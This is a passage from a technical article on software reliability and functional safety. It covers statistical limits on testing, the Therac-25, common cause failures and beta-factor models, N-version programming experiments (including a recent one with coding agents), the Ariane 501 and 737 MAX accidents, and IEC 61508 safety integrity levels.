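| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | About 342,000 years |

The figure for 2,700 hours is a limit and not an estimate, so the true rate could have been far lower.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a Bayesian method, which updates an observer's initial beliefs with evidence. If the observer begins with no view about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure the program has an even chance of running another t hours without one. So after 2,700 hours without a failure, the Therac-25 would have an even chance of completing the next 2,700.

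An observer who starts with a stronger belief in a program's reliability will end with one, but little of that belief will come from the test. In one example, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for a thousand. To conclude that the program meets this requirement, the observer must have given it at least about a 46 percent chance before the test began.

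### Representative use

The bound holds only if the test resembles later use and the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, and give an example in which a similar mix is not enough. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. If that combination never appears in the manufacturer's operating records but a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the program will fail unexpectedly despite years of clean records.

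They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Presumably the signals had always been present when the program was used before, so its record could not reveal the dependence.

The Therac machines met neither condition. The Tyler operator typed faster as she gained experience, so her earlier sessions did not represent the later ones. Anyone who counted the Therac-20's years of blown fuses as failure-free would have used the wrong T when calculating 3/T.

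Testers can also miss a failure because they are checking for the wrong thing. Malm, Vuori and colleagues point out in *Safety-critical software in machinery applications* (2011) that mistakes in a specification are usually omissions, which are hard to find because people test the program against the same specification. More testing against that specification will not help find them. This matters a great deal if Leveson is right that nearly all software-related accidents begin with flawed requirements.

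### A billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini note that a system meeting the requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would still have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement is less extravagant than it sounds. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failure.

Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for a slightly stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years for a single copy. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Real projects can rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is expensive. One failure is also too few for a sound statistical conclusion, and a test with reasonable error rates would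 take about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Engineers do not have to rely on clean running alone, and the two papers of 1993 examine the other evidence they might use.

One source of evidence about a program's reliability is its history of repairs. Testers run the program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. A *reliability growth model* then uses the times between past failures to predict the time to the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider these predictions often accurate when the reliability target is modest. But the faults found first tend to be those that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was about 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures and 1/70 after 130. In some large systems, about a third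 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an experimental program to the aircraft target and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach it. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A good track record is also too little evidence that a new program meets its target. Suppose a company has used the same development method for n products, and every one met its target. For an observer who starts with no view of the method, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next program misses its target. Few companies could show even ten successes, because it is just as hard to show that an earlier product met a target of 10⁻⁹.

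Designers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the machine follow the majority. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they assumed the versions fail independently, they would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

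Aviation authorities have approved aircraft with such software anyway. The American and European guidance for airborne software acknowledged that no method could estimate the probability of remaining errors with enough confidence, and specified good development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice falls far short of demonstrating the required rate. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems that can be checked rigorously, reports that an official of the British authority that certified the Airbus A320 admitted the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

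### AECL's figure of 10⁻⁴

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that AECL's analysis after the accidents used a generic software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours. With this figure AECL at least acknowledged that software fails, which it had not done with the 10⁻¹¹ in the 1983 fault tree.

The Therac-25 would have had to run for 30,000 hours without a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, but it had six overdoses. If software caused all six, that rate implies about 60,000 hours of operation, or about 5,500 hours for each of the eleven machines. That is possible if the company counted all the time the machines were switched on.

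Even then, 10⁻⁴ would be a rate for all dangerous failures combined, in a program that AECL had since changed. AECL's report acknowledged that many of the fault trees included a computer malfunction, so their results depended on the rate the analysts chose for it.

### Leveson's objection to probabilities

Leveson goes further than the claim in the two 1993 papers that nobody can measure very low failure rates for software. She argues that nobody can assess the probability of a specific software flaw causing a serious loss. Even if someone could, she argues, the calculation would require so much information about the flaw that fixing it would be easier.

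The fault at Yakima shows what she means. The program skipped its turntable check on one pass in 256. If the turntable was in the field-light position and the operator gave the "set" command at a random moment, the chance of hitting that pass was about 1 in 256. But anyone who knew enough to calculate this could have removed the fault with the small change AECL eventually made. Before anyone knew about the counter that caused the skipped checks, no one could have calculated the probability.

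Leveson's alternative is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which began after the loss of the *Thresher*. SUBSAFE bases decisions only on "Objective Quality Evidence", meaning statements of fact about a product, based on observations, measurements or tests, that others can verify. A properly kept log of 2,700 hours of use would qualify, but a prediction that the machine will fail less than once in 900 hours next year would not, because nobody can verify it yet. Where accurate probabilities are unavailable, Leveson recommends designing for the worst case.

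Her objection is convincing against a probability assigned to one undiscovered flaw, such as a number in AECL's fault tree. It is less convincing against a failure rate for the whole program, because a long test can put an upper limit on that rate even if nobody knows what the flaws are.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reply to engineers who reject probabilities for design faults. They argue that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Someone who prefers one set of development practices to another must believe that it makes accidents less frequent, which is already a claim about probability. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system, they count this as a benefit of the method.

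The two sides would probably agree about most real cases. Neither would accept a figure of 10⁻⁹ for a complicated program based on ordinary testing, and both criticise industries for relying on unsupported claims. Even someone who shares Leveson's doubts can use the 3/T bound to expose such claims, because it requires no estimate of any particular flaw.

### Testing on realistic demands

Statistical testing can make it practical to test for long enough, especially for equipment that acts rarely. The shutdown system of a nuclear reactor may do nothing for years, so the important measure is its chance of failing when needed. Showing that this chance is no higher than 10⁻⁴ per demand takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, and testers can generate them one after another instead of waiting for real emergencies.

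Butler and Finelli accept this in principle. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the time needed for their aircraft target depends on how often the real system receives an input:

| Inputs to the real system | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 16 months |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubt this helps much in practice. An aircraft's flight controls need at least ten inputs a second, and slower systems usually do more calculation per input, so each test takes longer.

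Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testers could by then run very large numbers of tests on emulators, programs that imitate the real computer. A thousand emulators, each handling one demand a second, would get through 3 billion in five weeks. But at that scale other doubts matter more. The testers need an automatic way to decide whether each answer was right, and any mistake in it affects every test. They also need to know what realistic demands look like, including the rare ones.

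The reply therefore succeeds for moderate targets on equipment that acts on demand. For continuous control at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the premise still stands.

### Combining proof with operating experience

There is a Bayesian argument against the premise that no other evidence can make up the difference. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini emphasise the *probability of perfection*, the chance that a program contains no relevant fault and so will never fail, however long it runs. Proof and careful review provide direct evidence about this chance, while testing provides evidence about how often a faulty program would fail.

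Suppose that a proof leaves an assessor 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and that the program then runs for 2,700 hours without a dangerous failure. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test. One that causes very rare failures could have escaped the test, but it adds little danger. The worst case is a fault between these two, causing about one failure per 2,700 hours.

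If q is the assessor's initial probability that there is a fault, then by Bayes' theorem the chance of a dangerous failure in the next hour is at most q/((1 − q)eT), where e is about 2.72. Here q is 0.1, so the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. An observer who began with no view about the failure rate would put that chance at 1/2,701, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the proof lowers the figure by a factor of about 25.

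But to reach 10⁻⁹ with the same test, the assessor's doubt about the proof, q, would have to be only about seven in a million. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Their earlier paper concluded that combining sources of evidence gives better results than any single source, but not dramatically better.

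### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. Its advocates reject the argument's second premise, that engineers should treat a program as a black box with a failure rate. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only a sample that may not be representative.

On some computers, nobody can calculate the longest time a program might take. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Kästner (2015) argues for choosing a computer with predictable behaviour and proving an upper limit on that time, rather than estimating the risk statistically on an unpredictable one.

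In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two difficulties with proving software correct. Proofs and the tools that produce them can contain errors, although Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem. The more basic difficulty is that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They thought proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. Researchers have since verified small operating system kernels, so that part of their assessment is out of date.

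Trying to prove that the beam settings always matched the turntable would have exposed the race condition behind the Tyler accidents, if someone had thought to specify that they must match. Verification is therefore good at catching coding errors like those in the Therac-25, but much worse at catching the missing requirements that Leveson blames for most accidents.

### Asking less of the software

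Designers can also avoid the problem by building systems that don't need the software itself to be extremely reliable. In the early 1990s, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow designers to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate protection.

Suppose that a machine may injure someone no more than once in 10 million hours, and that only its software prevents this. Testing the software to that rate would take 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. Now add a wired interlock that fails to stop the hazard only once in every 10,000 software failures. The software may then fail once per 1,000 hours, and testing it to that rate takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months. Testing the interlock would take 30,000 failure-free operations, which a rig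 could finish in three weeks at one per minute, although this would show little about how a switch performs after ten years of wear.

The interlock is easy to test because it is simple. Littlewood and Strigini warn that building a complicated function in hardware is usually no solution, because the design is then about as hard to check as a program. The calculation multiplies two probabilities, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, which is valid only if whatever makes the software fail does not also disable the interlock.

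## Independence and common cause failure

Two protections on the same machine usually have something in common, and what they share can account for most of the remaining danger.

### What independence means

Two failures, A and B, are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a basement has two flood pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. If instead half of each pump's failures come from a single fuse that supplies both, each pump is as reliable as before, but both fail about once in 200 attempts.

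Safety engineers need only half of this definition. The failure of one part must not cause the failure of another or make it more likely. If one failure made the other less likely, the probability of both failing would be lower than the product of their separate probabilities, which is no problem for safety.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, distinguishes two ways parts can lose independence. In a cascading failure, one part fails and causes another to fail, as when a burst pump floods the one beside it. In a common cause failure, one shared cause, such as a blown fuse, disables several parts directly.

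Designers have several techniques that promote independence, and it is easy to mistake them for it:

- *Redundancy* means having more than one means of performing a function, such as two smoke alarms.
- *Diversity* means performing the function by different means, such as a smoke alarm and a heat alarm.
- *Physical separation* means putting distance or a barrier between the parts, such as alarms in different rooms.

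A smoke alarm in the hall and a heat alarm in the kitchen are redundant, diverse and separate, but if both run on mains electricity without batteries, a power cut silences them both. An inspector can check those three properties on a drawing, but independence depends on how the parts fail, so a designer has to argue for it one cause of failure at a time. Diversity also gives technicians less practice with each kind of device, which Hauge and colleagues warn can introduce human errors.

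### What two protections can share

Engineers who study common cause failures separate the root cause, the basic reason a part fails, from the coupling factor, which exposes several parts to the same cause. In an example from Hauge and colleagues, sand in a pipe is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that two similar valves sit in the same stretch of pipe. Neither alone is enough to disable both valves. A sand filter would remove the cause, and moving one valve elsewhere would remove the coupling.

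Suppose that a machine has two protections, each of which should stop its rollers when the guard opens. A fault in anything they share can defeat both:

| What they share | How both can fail |
|---|---|
| Sensor | One guard switch feeds both, and it sticks in the closed position |
| Processor | Both checks run on one PLC, which freezes with the motor output on |
| Power | Both need electricity to apply a brake, and the supply fails |
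| Network | Both send a stop message over one cable, and the cable breaks |
| Specification | Both designs assume that the rollers stop within one second, but they take three |
| Author | One engineer designs both and misunderstands how the guard opens |
| Maintainer | One technician adjusts both switches with the same faulty gauge |

A wiring diagram would show a shared sensor, processor, supply or cable, but not that the same person calibrated both devices or that two teams worked from the same wrong assumption. If Leveson is right that most software-related accidents begin with flawed requirements, a shared specification is especially dangerous, because using separate equipment and teams does not correct its errors.

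In one incident in the Norwegian study, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all took their hydraulic power from one unit, so they were all exposed to any mistake in its maintenance. Technicians had recently overhauled and flushed the unit, probably leaving air in the lines, which could slow even valves in perfect condition.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers need a way to include shared causes in their calculations without listing every one. The usual method is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

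λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The beta-factor model divides failures into those that affect one channel (one complete path that can perform the safety function) and those from shared causes, which it assumes disable every channel at once. If β, the fraction of failures from shared causes, is 10 percent, then one failure in ten disables all the channels.

The same split works for the probability p that a channel fails on demand. If either of two channels can stop the machine alone, the hazard gets through when both fail separately or when a shared cause disables them together:

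P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp.

If each of two safeguards fails with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from shared causes that disable both, then separate failures contribute 0.009², or 0.000081, to the probability that both fail, and shared causes contribute 0.001. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, about eleven times the 10⁻⁴ expected if the failures were independent. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the total.

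| Identical channels, any one of which is enough | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Two | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.08 × 10⁻³ |
| Three | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |

If each channel fails on 1 percent of demands (p = 0.01) and the failures are independent, adding a third channel to a pair cuts the probability of system failure by a factor of 100. If 10 percent of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables every channel (β = 0.1), the third channel cuts it by only about 7 percent, because adding identical channels cannot bring the total below βp. Halving β would help far more, cutting the two-channel figure to about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Many plants also require two out of three channels to agree, so that one faulty channel cannot shut down production. With β at 10 percent, that arrangement fails on about 1.2 × 10⁻³ of demands, slightly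 more often than two channels where either can trigger the shutdown.

The model is crude, because in practice a shared cause often disables some channels and spares others. If shared causes that disabled two channels spared the third half of the time, all three would fail about once in 2,000 demands instead of once in 1,000. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* (2024) mentions alternatives such as the alpha-factor model, which uses separate fractions for events that disable two channels, three channels and so on. The calculated benefit of a third channel is larger with these models, but still far less than a factor of 100.

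The value of β is also uncertain. IEC 61508 offers a checklist of about 40 questions that produces a value between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues instead reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six installations and classified the failures with the staff who ran the equipment. They estimated β at 12 percent for shutdown valves, 15 percent for gas and fire detectors and 20 percent for fire dampers. A 2013 industry handbook had given 5 to 7 percent for the same equipment, so earlier calculations for redundant systems were probably too optimistic.

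Even with a careful count, the estimate of β is uncertain. Of the 54 hidden dangerous failures of level sensors, 13 occurred in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 percent, but counting each event as the failure of only two sensors gives 13 percent, and a third method gives 18 percent. The study also counted failures of similar devices that did not protect against the same hazard, which may make β too high.

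Two computers that run the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake, so β is effectively 100 percent for software errors. Redundancy against these errors therefore requires different programs.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the machine follows the majority. It is the most direct attempt to produce programs that fail independently. If the versions do fail independently, the voted result can be far more reliable than any single version. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Leveson later investigated the Therac-25.

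The program in Knight and Leveson's experiment was part of a simple anti-missile system. It read simulated radar data, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal and were told not to discuss it. Each version then had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version so that a common set would not filter out faults that several versions shared.

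They ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if it crashed or got any of its 241 outputs wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such cases at about 127 if the versions had failed independently. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher.

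Common teaching did not explain the result, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. One of these faults arose because more than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0 degrees. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

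Versions of a program written by programmers who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical explanation in 1985, based on some inputs being harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each version independently has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because any input on which one version fails is also hard for the other.

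### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment in papers and talks. Knight and Leveson responded about five years after their first results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply quotes the critics at length, but it is one side's account.

Critics argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming. They said that 200 test cases were too few, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also claimed that a later UCLA study had produced different results, with very few identical faults.

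Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 cases were only an entry check, after the students had done their own testing. Their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than any rate reported for the UCLA experiments. The UCLA study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, so its programmers had less freedom to differ than those who worked from Knight and Leveson's six pages. The UCLA study also counted identical faults instead of coincident failures. That method would have missed many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's programs, because they came from faults that looked unrelated.

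A separate NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, also found that the versions did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the experiment, which was published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

The narrow claim that separately written programs did not fail independently held up well against the criticism. The critics suggested that a stricter process would restore independence, but this remained a conjecture because the UCLA study did not test for it. Knight and Leveson claimed less than people sometimes attribute to them. Voting among three of their versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a nearly eighteenfold improvement. Based on the versions' individual failure counts, the rate would have been about 0.000001 if they had failed independently. Anyone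 who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 30.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voted system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but Joseph's objection has more force for a machine that can stop safely, because it may treat disagreement as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson's original article describes railway signalling near Gothenburg that works this way. Two different programs run side by side, and the signals turn red if their results differ. Such a system is dangerous only when both programs make the same mistake, but the experiment shows that this does happen.

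### The same experiment with AI programmers

Language models have made it easier to write extra versions of a program, so researchers have returned to the question of whether versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. They then ran the 48 programs that passed a 200-case check on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

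Writing the programs in different languages gave very little protection. Shape of Code counted 426 cases on which two or more Pascal programs failed together, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were only 429 such cases in total, nearly all of them must have caused at least two programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity in the specification caused none of the shared faults in their own experiment.

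Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 short programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Varying the model helped more than varying the language or the prompt. Both studies used small, self-contained problems, so neither can show how large systems would behave.

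### Ariane 501: identical backups

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Two inertial reference systems measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence:

1. A routine from the older Ariane 4, useful only before lift-off, kept running during the flight.
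2. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The number became too large for the 16-bit format into which the program converted it. That format holds nothing above 32,767.
3. The conversion error shut down the standby unit.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
5. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

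Wear may well have affected the two redundant units independently, but they shared this fault, and a third identical unit would have shut down as well.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. AECL's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25 had made a similar assumption about errors in running the program. Shutting down a unit and switching to its backup makes sense when a component has broken, but not when the program has received a number it cannot handle, because the backup will receive the same number.

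A backup with a separately written program might have saved the rocket, but a second team could also have assumed the old velocities, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and more authority

Boeing equipped its 737 MAX airliner with a flight control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. An early version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and acted only if both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the acceleration were high. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, removed the acceleration condition there and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

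The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one of them on any flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The aircraft's second sensor gave MCAS no protection because MCAS did not read it. The main defence against an MCAS error was the pilots, who were supposed to recognise the problem and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. But the same false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed displays disagree, so the problem was harder to recognise. A single fault therefore created the hazard and made the defence against it more likely to fail.

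Giving MCAS more authority over the 737 MAX's stabilizer made its dependence on a single sensor much more dangerous, since pilots have more room for a slow or confused response when a sensor error causes only a small movement. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay inactive if they differ too much.

### Triton: a separate system that attackers could reach

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the equipment that ran the plant, and each used three processors that voted on the result, which is a strong design against ordinary faults. But the plant's engineers programmed the controllers from a computer that the attackers could reach over the network. A physical key switch on the controllers could have blocked changes to their program, but reportedly someone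 had left it in a position that allowed them.

The attack failed because some controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, which was the safe state. Voting between processors does not protect against someone who can change the program, because all three processors receive the change.

Protection systems are independent only with respect to particular causes of failure. Two systems can fail independently from wear, yet one intruder can disable both. A value of β based on maintenance records does not account for an attacker, who will look for whatever the protections have in common.

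### Hardware that obeys the software

A hardware device can also depend on the software it should check. Suppose a designer adds a second contactor to the motor supply of the programmed guard, and the PLC controls both contactors. If one contactor's contacts weld shut, the other can still cut the power. But the same program decides when to open both, so if it misreads the guard switch, it holds both closed. Leveson criticised this kind of arrangement in 2017.

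A *watchdog timer* is a separate circuit that cuts the motor's power unless the program resets it at regular intervals, say every tenth of a second. If the processor freezes, the resets stop and so do the rollers. But if the program keeps running and treats an open guard as closed, it goes on resetting the timer and the rollers keep turning. To protect against such wrong decisions as well, the designer would need something like the wired guard.

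## What IEC 61508 requires

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of safety functions from relays. When programmable controllers reached industry, many engineers doubted that software could safely do the same job. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists their reasons. A relay circuit was easier to understand and check than a program, a fault in code could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it, and changing a program could introduce new faults. But programmable equipment could report its own faults and handle plants too large for relays. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, sets the conditions under which software may perform a safety function.

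The standard has seven parts, and anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, but a third is close to publication. On 1 June 2026, IEC registered the final text of the new Part 3, which covers software, for approval. A standards database gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the final votes on the new Parts 1 and 3. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its web page *Standards Development*.

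Several industries have their own versions of IEC 61508. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to oil refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 edition of IEC 61511's first part unchanged. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the set now on sale, contains the 2016 edition, so the wording of a clause may have changed since 2003.

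The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with a separate series, IEC 60601, so a modern successor to the Therac-25 would probably not have to meet the standard. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition no longer lists medical equipment among the exclusions.

### Equipment, hazards and risk

According to IEC's contents list, clauses 7.4 to 7.6 of Part 1 in the 2010 edition cover hazard and risk analysis, overall safety requirements, and the allocation of those requirements. The analysis starts with the *equipment under control*, the machine, plant or vehicle that could do harm. This excludes the safety systems, because the analyst first has to find out how dangerous the equipment is without them. Lundteigen warns against defining the equipment too narrowly. For example, analysing a ship's propeller alone would miss its interaction with the engine.

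The analyst then asks what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. For a washing machine, the hazards are the rotating drum and the water. The hazardous event is the door opening while the drum turns, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. The analysis also covers the ordinary control system, since its failures may cause the event.

Clause 8.2.1 of IEC 61511-1 (2003) requires analysts to consider human error and to cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Such an analysis should include an operator correcting a typing mistake, as happened at Tyler.

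### Sharing out the risk reduction

The design must reduce the risk the analyst finds to the level the owner or regulator accepts. Designers divide this risk reduction among several protections, which can be mechanical, electrical or programmable.

Suppose a chemical plant has a pressure vessel whose control system fails dangerously once in ten years and lets the pressure climb. The owner will accept one rupture in 50,000 years, so the plant needs a risk reduction factor of 5,000. A mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 demands provides a factor of 100. A safety function that shuts off the feed must provide the remaining factor of 50, so it may fail in up to 2 percent of demands. Without the relief valve, it could fail at most once in 5,000 demands.

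This arithmetic works only if the control system, the relief valve and the shutdown fail independently. Clause 9.5 of IEC 61511-1 (2003) requires designers to assess whether they do, and gives the example of a substance that plugs both the relief valve and the pressure sensors. According to a note to clause 8.2.1, if the control system and the protection use the same kind of equipment, whatever makes the control system fail may already have disabled the protection. Analysts often cannot see this before the protection is designed, so they may have to repeat the calculation later.

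### Four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The measure used to assign a level depends on how often the function has to act. Functions in *low-demand mode*, which act less than once a year on average, are measured by their average probability of failure on demand. Functions in *high-demand mode*, which act once a year or more, and in *continuous mode*, which run as part of normal operation, are measured by their rate of dangerous failures per hour.

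| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to support the weakest claim in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
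| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,200 years) |

The last column applies the 3/T bound to the highest failure rate in each range. Testing even SIL 1 in continuous mode would take about 34 years on one machine.

The shutdown on the pressure vessel is allowed to fail in 2 percent of cases, so it needs SIL 1. Without the relief valve, it would need SIL 3. IEC 61508 leaves the choice of SIL for each hazard to the risk analysis and to each industry. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve. Certification companies issue "SIL certificates" for single products, but a function that connects a certified controller to an unsuitable sensor does not reach SIL 3.

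The 2010 edition also sets the lowest failure rate that anyone may claim for a single system at 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which IEC considers the best achievable for fairly complex equipment such as computers. AECL's probability of 10⁻¹¹ for a wrong energy selection was far below both limits, though it covered only one cause rather than a whole safety function.

Few designers in the process industry rely on SIL 4. Under clause 9.3.1 of IEC 61511-1 (2003), they should avoid it where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant. They should first consider making the process itself safer or adding another layer of protection. Railway signalling has fewer alternatives, and Lundteigen notes that many of its functions meet SIL 4.

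Two systems can also be combined to meet a higher SIL than either meets alone. A note in the 2003 edition gives the example of a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system meeting a need for SIL 3. The smallest risk reduction factors in their ranges are 100 and 10, which multiply to 1,000, the smallest factor for SIL 3. As the beta-factor model shows, failures with a shared cause can remove much of that gain.

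### When a control system need not count as safety-related

A control system's failures can create the hazard, yet most control systems were not developed to any SIL. Clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1 in the first edition sets conditions under which that is acceptable. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To …*, a help page from a manufacturer of industrial controllers, summarises them:

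- The designers allow for a dangerous failure rate higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is one failure in about eleven years.
- They adequately demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate they have allowed for.
- They identify every dangerous way in which it could reasonably be expected to fail.
- They keep it separate from, and independent of, all the safety-related systems.

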